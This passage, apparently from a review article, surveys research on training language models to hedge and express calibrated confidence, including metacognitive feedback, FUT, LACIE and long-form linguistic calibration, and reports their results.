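| Original | 0.60, 31% | 0.54, 55% |
| FUT | 0.66, 31% | 0.67, 38% |
| Ordinary RL | 0.77, 40% | 0.51, 59% |
| Metacognitive feedback, numbers | 0.84, 41% | 0.83, 57% |
| Metacognitive feedback, hedges | 0.82, 41% | 0.83, 57% |

Metacognitive feedback produced higher faithfulness than ordinary RL, by 0.07 for Llama and 0.32 for Qwen. Most of Qwen's gain came from better transfer. Ordinary RL had raised Qwen's faithfulness to 0.75 on PopQA but left it at 0.20 on a set of questions about hallucinations, where Qwen reached 0.82 with metacognitive feedback.

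The self-prediction may not explain all of the improvement. Even a poor prediction nearly doubles the learning signal, so some of the improvement could come from giving more weight to faithful answers, regardless of how accurate the predictions are.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of training questions. The researchers had the model rate how well its wording matched its confidence, then trained on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen's accuracy fell to 23%, less than half its original level. A developer who copied the reward but not the question selection could therefore make a model much less accurate.

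FUT did worse here than in the tests by Eikema and colleagues, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 17 points. The different models and the revised scale may explain some of this, but the result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning on hedged answers always preserves accuracy.

Both of these reinforcement-learning methods reward confidence given as a number, partly because phrases such as "I guess" are hard to score. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a small model to score hedged sentences, using people's ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with about 14 for the best GPT-5 prompt, and it scored a test set in seconds instead of minutes. The test included only sentences on which at least three raters roughly agreed, so the error on more ambiguous hedges is probably larger. A fast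 scorer could let developers reward hedges directly during training. Tao and colleagues used SFT instead, and report that Qwen 8B's hedges became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Training for a listener

Another approach is to judge the wording by its effect on a listener. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, sampled ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions from Mistral-7B. A second copy of the model acted as the listener and decided whether to accept each answer. The researchers blanked out the answer itself, so the listener had to go by how sure the rest of the text sounded.

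The researchers then formed preference pairs. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected ranked highest, followed by right answers that it rejected, and then wrong answers that it accepted. They used about 14,000 of these pairs for DPO.

To test the result on people, they showed five crowdworkers trivia answers, told them the answers came from a teammate, and excluded questions the workers knew the answer to.

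| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answer rejected | 10 | 24 |

The workers accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 41% afterwards, but accepted right answers about as often as before. The study is small, but it measures whether hedges serve their purpose of helping people decide when to rely on an answer.

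In ordinary preference training, DPO greatly increased confident errors, and Huang and colleagues could only partly contain them by capping its margins. Here DPO made a model hedge and abstain more when it was wrong, so the preference data must explain much of DPO's effect on tone. A control supports this. DPO on pairs that favoured right answers regardless of tone raised the AUC of the listener's judgements only from 0.54 to 0.58, while the full method raised it to 0.74.

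The trained model offered no answer to 25% of the questions, up from less than 1%, although its training data contained no abstentions. On TruthfulQA, which it wasn't trained on, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%. Some of its high-confidence answers were rude. For example, it added "Duh" after correctly giving the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with 100% confidence.

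Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, apply the idea to whole paragraphs. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on summaries of its own sampled paragraphs, in which claims that appeared more often got more confident wording. They then trained the model with PPO. A simulated reader saw a paragraph and answered a related question by assigning probabilities to the possible answers. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

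Suppose Yamoussoukro has a 70% chance of being right and Abidjan 30%. A paragraph that leads the reader to assign those probabilities scores −0.61 on average. One that makes the reader 99% sure of Yamoussoukro scores −1.39, because the penalty is large when the answer is Abidjan. The logarithm would reward deliberate errors in the method of Damani and colleagues, but it doesn't here, because the score depends on the probability of the true answer, and writing "certainly not Paris" does little to raise that probability.

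Readers made better calibrated predictions from these paragraphs than from those of a Llama 2 model trained only for accuracy, and were right at least as often. This held for human readers on trivia, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions too. The method also improved calibration and accuracy in short biographies, which the model hadn't been trained to write. But Band and colleagues attribute some of the gain in accuracy to less precise claims, which are easier to get right. The hedges also make the text tiring to read. In one biography of a racing-car designer, nearly every sentence contains a phrase such as "I estimate with 75% confidence".

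### Would raters accept the hedges?

The crowdworkers in the *LACIE* study believed hedged answers appropriately, but that doesn't mean they would have preferred them. In the study of metacognitive feedback, people favoured the method's hedges over FUT's in about 96% of comparisons of qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Both styles were hedged, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer either to a plain answer.

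Most developers also train on general preference data. If a developer used FUT and then ran RLHF with a reward model that penalised hedges, the RLHF would probably remove many of the hedges that FUT had added. The developer could put the hedging stage last, or remove the penalty from the reward model, as Fein and colleagues did. None of the experiments above tested whether informative hedges remain after a later round of ordinary preference training.

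Adding the hedges after the model has answered avoids the conflict. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how sure an answer sounds, correct that estimate using questions with known answers, and look up phrases that express the corrected confidence. Another language model then rewrites the answer using those phrases. They report that calibration improved by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used to fit the correction. The method doesn't change the assistant, but every answer has to be rewritten.

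All of these results come from research models. The closest thing to a report on a deployed assistant is Meta's account of Llama 3, which Meta fine-tuned on examples chosen to match what the model already knew. This addresses the same mismatch as FUT, but it avoids unfamiliar facts instead of teaching the model to hedge them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published that they want their assistants to express uncertainty well, but these stated aims don't identify the training methods used.
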